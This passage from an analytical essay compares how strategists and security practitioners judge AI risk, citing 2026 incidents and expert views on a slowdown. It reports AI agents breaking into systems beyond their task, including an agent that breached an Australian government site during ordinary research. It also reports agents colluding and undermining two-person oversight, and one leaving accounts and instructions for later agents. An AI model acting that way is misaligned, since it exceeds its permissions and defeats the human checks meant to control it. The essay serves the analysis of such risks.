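Organisations often require two people to approve a sensitive action because a dishonest employee will find it hard to recruit another. But at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents cooperated within days, and in the British tests one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Having one AI agent supervise another may therefore provide much less protection than having a second person do so.

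None of this shows that the models were trying to escape human control permanently. Three of the incidents took place in tests where developers had told agents to break into something and removed some of the usual safeguards. The Medicare incident is harder to explain that way because the agent's task was ordinary research, although it also lacked the safeguards of a public model.

### The strategist and the practitioner

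A national-security strategist tends to think of an American AI system as an asset, like a fighter jet, and of China as the threat. A computer-security practitioner also worries about foreign hackers, but has to ask what the system itself can access and who could stop it. The two may therefore interpret the same event differently. When an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website, no rival gained anything. A strategist who thinks mainly about relative power could almost ignore the break-in, but a practitioner would treat it like any other breach.

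The division isn't strict. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* treated the attack on Hugging Face as a national-security matter, because AI makes it harder for the country's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, to steal other countries' secrets and protect Australia's. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that after the attack the agency urged care in deploying AI agents and said the event showed both opportunities and risks.

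Yoshua Bengio tried to reconcile the two views for a group of American security experts. His *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* lists four separate dangers: an adversary's use of AI, manipulation of democratic debate, the concentration of power in whoever controls the first superintelligence, and loss of human control. He wants remedies for each that don't worsen the others, and warns that racing to beat an adversary could greatly increase the last three. Better security for the most advanced models would help with all four, since it keeps the models away from adversaries and from anyone at home who might misuse them.

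Strategists and practitioners should therefore agree easily on security at AI companies, but they are more likely to disagree about speed. A strategist who thinks a few months' lead could be decisive will see each extra test as lost time, while a practitioner who has just learned that an open connection went unnoticed for months will want more testing.

### What practitioners said about a slowdown

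When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, TechRadar asked several security practitioners for their views. John Strand, who owns the security-testing company Black Hills Information Security, doubted that a slowdown could work while the United States and China both had enormous incentives to continue. He compared the moment to the nuclear arms race and thought restrictions would hold only once both countries and the main laboratories negotiated together. He did not argue that a joint slowdown would be dangerous.

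Oleksandr Yaremchuk, the technology chief of Manifold Security, supported the discussion about pacing but thought it could distract people from AI that is already in use. He pointed out that Hugging Face had noticed the attack before the people running OpenAI's agents did. He thought any organisation with an AI agent should know what the agent did, what it could access and whether anyone could have stopped it.

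Heath Mullins of ExtraHop was more welcoming of a slowdown because it would give companies time to see what AI is doing on their networks. He wants companies to rely on evidence of what agents actually do, since knowing what developers designed the agents to do is not enough.

In *Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”* (2026), David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, expected a slowdown to make little difference to cybersecurity. He thought models could already find an uncomfortable number of flaws and that the newest ones added only incremental improvements. In his view, defenders would gain more from better tools for using existing models, and from basics such as least privilege and a complete list of their equipment. His advice about the basics is sound, but the new flaws that OpenAI reported in Firefox two months later suggest that he underestimated what newer models can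 add.

These views also suit the speakers' companies, which benefit if customers conclude that they must buy protection whatever happens in frontier AI development. Manifold sells security for AI agents, ExtraHop sells network monitoring, and Cisco sells a range of security products. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and the 2026 incidents support much of it. But a handful of people, most of them chosen by one publication, can't represent the profession. None of these four argued that a slowdown would in itself leave defenders less safe, although politicians often make that argument on their behalf.

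*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) gives a fuller account of how a security researcher came to worry about AI. Nicholas Carlini, who specialises in attacking machine-learning systems, attended an OpenAI dinner in 2019 on behalf of Google to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious about its model GPT-2. He was right that GPT-2 would do no harm, but he came to think his reason was bad, since the model was safe only because it wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and later models would be more capable.

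Carlini describes dangers ranging from cheap, personalised fraud to human extinction. He considers the extreme outcomes less likely and expects lesser harms to come first, so he hopes that policies against the lesser harms can later grow to cover the extreme ones. That approach depends on slow progress, because a model that improved itself from moderately capable to superhuman within weeks would leave no time to learn from the early damage. He says people might try a pause if they can't prevent the nearer harms, but he doesn't expect one.

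Carlini also warned that an AI system given an impossible task would go ahead without admitting that it couldn't do it. In 2026, impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to both OpenAI's and AISI's incidents, although what the agents did was worse than failing quietly. Carlini wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, so his decision to join Anthropic may have influenced his views or resulted from them.

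### Professional biases

People whose job is to imagine attacks can come to treat those attacks as likely. The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticised this habit in a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking*, because it replaces an estimate of risk with a frightening story and ignores the downsides of the response.

The best-known example comes from Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, in November 2001. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suppose a response costs $1 billion and would fully prevent the harm. At a probability of 1%, it is worth the money only if the harm exceeds $100 billion, but someone who treats 1% as a certainty would pay for it whenever the harm exceeds $1 billion.

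An ordinary calculation may also justify acting on a 1% chance of a harm as large as extinction. The doctrine fails when there is more than one such danger. If permanent Chinese dominance and loss of control from a race each have at least a 1% chance of happening, the doctrine requires a government both to race and to stop. Sunstein found the same paralysis in the strong precautionary principle.

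Career incentives also affect what professionals report. Officials who miss an attack may lose their jobs, while those who warn of one that never comes can say the warning helped prevent it. Security companies profit more directly from alarm. In *Securing the Frontier*, an analysis for the security company Claroty, Stifel describes how ChatGPT and then Mythos each shocked the field, and recommends steady preparation instead of repeated "hyperventilation".

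People also have other incentives not to report failures. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It also says that while drafting its report on OpenAI, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare incident suggests that outsiders may not hear of every failure.

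The shortage of data makes all these biases harder to correct. Anthropic's figures amount to one harmful run in about 23,500, and AISI's to one in about 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, mostly because Anthropic searched a huge and varied collection of tests, whereas AISI ran one difficult challenge with internet access. AISI's ten runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often an agent will misbehave in a bank.

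A clean test record can also be misleading. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no incidents, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A company running a million similar tasks a day could still have up to about 3,000 incidents daily. Real use also differs from tests, and a new model may behave differently from the one tested.

Commentators drew different conclusions from the same few cases. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, cautioned that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, though it said the risk was no longer hypothetical. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called that attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The reports from Britain and Australia have since made a pattern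 more plausible, but nobody can yet calculate the chance that a future system will escape control. The evidence is no better for calculating the chance that a rival will use AI to dominate other countries. Professionals who assess either risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence therefore still have to guess those values.
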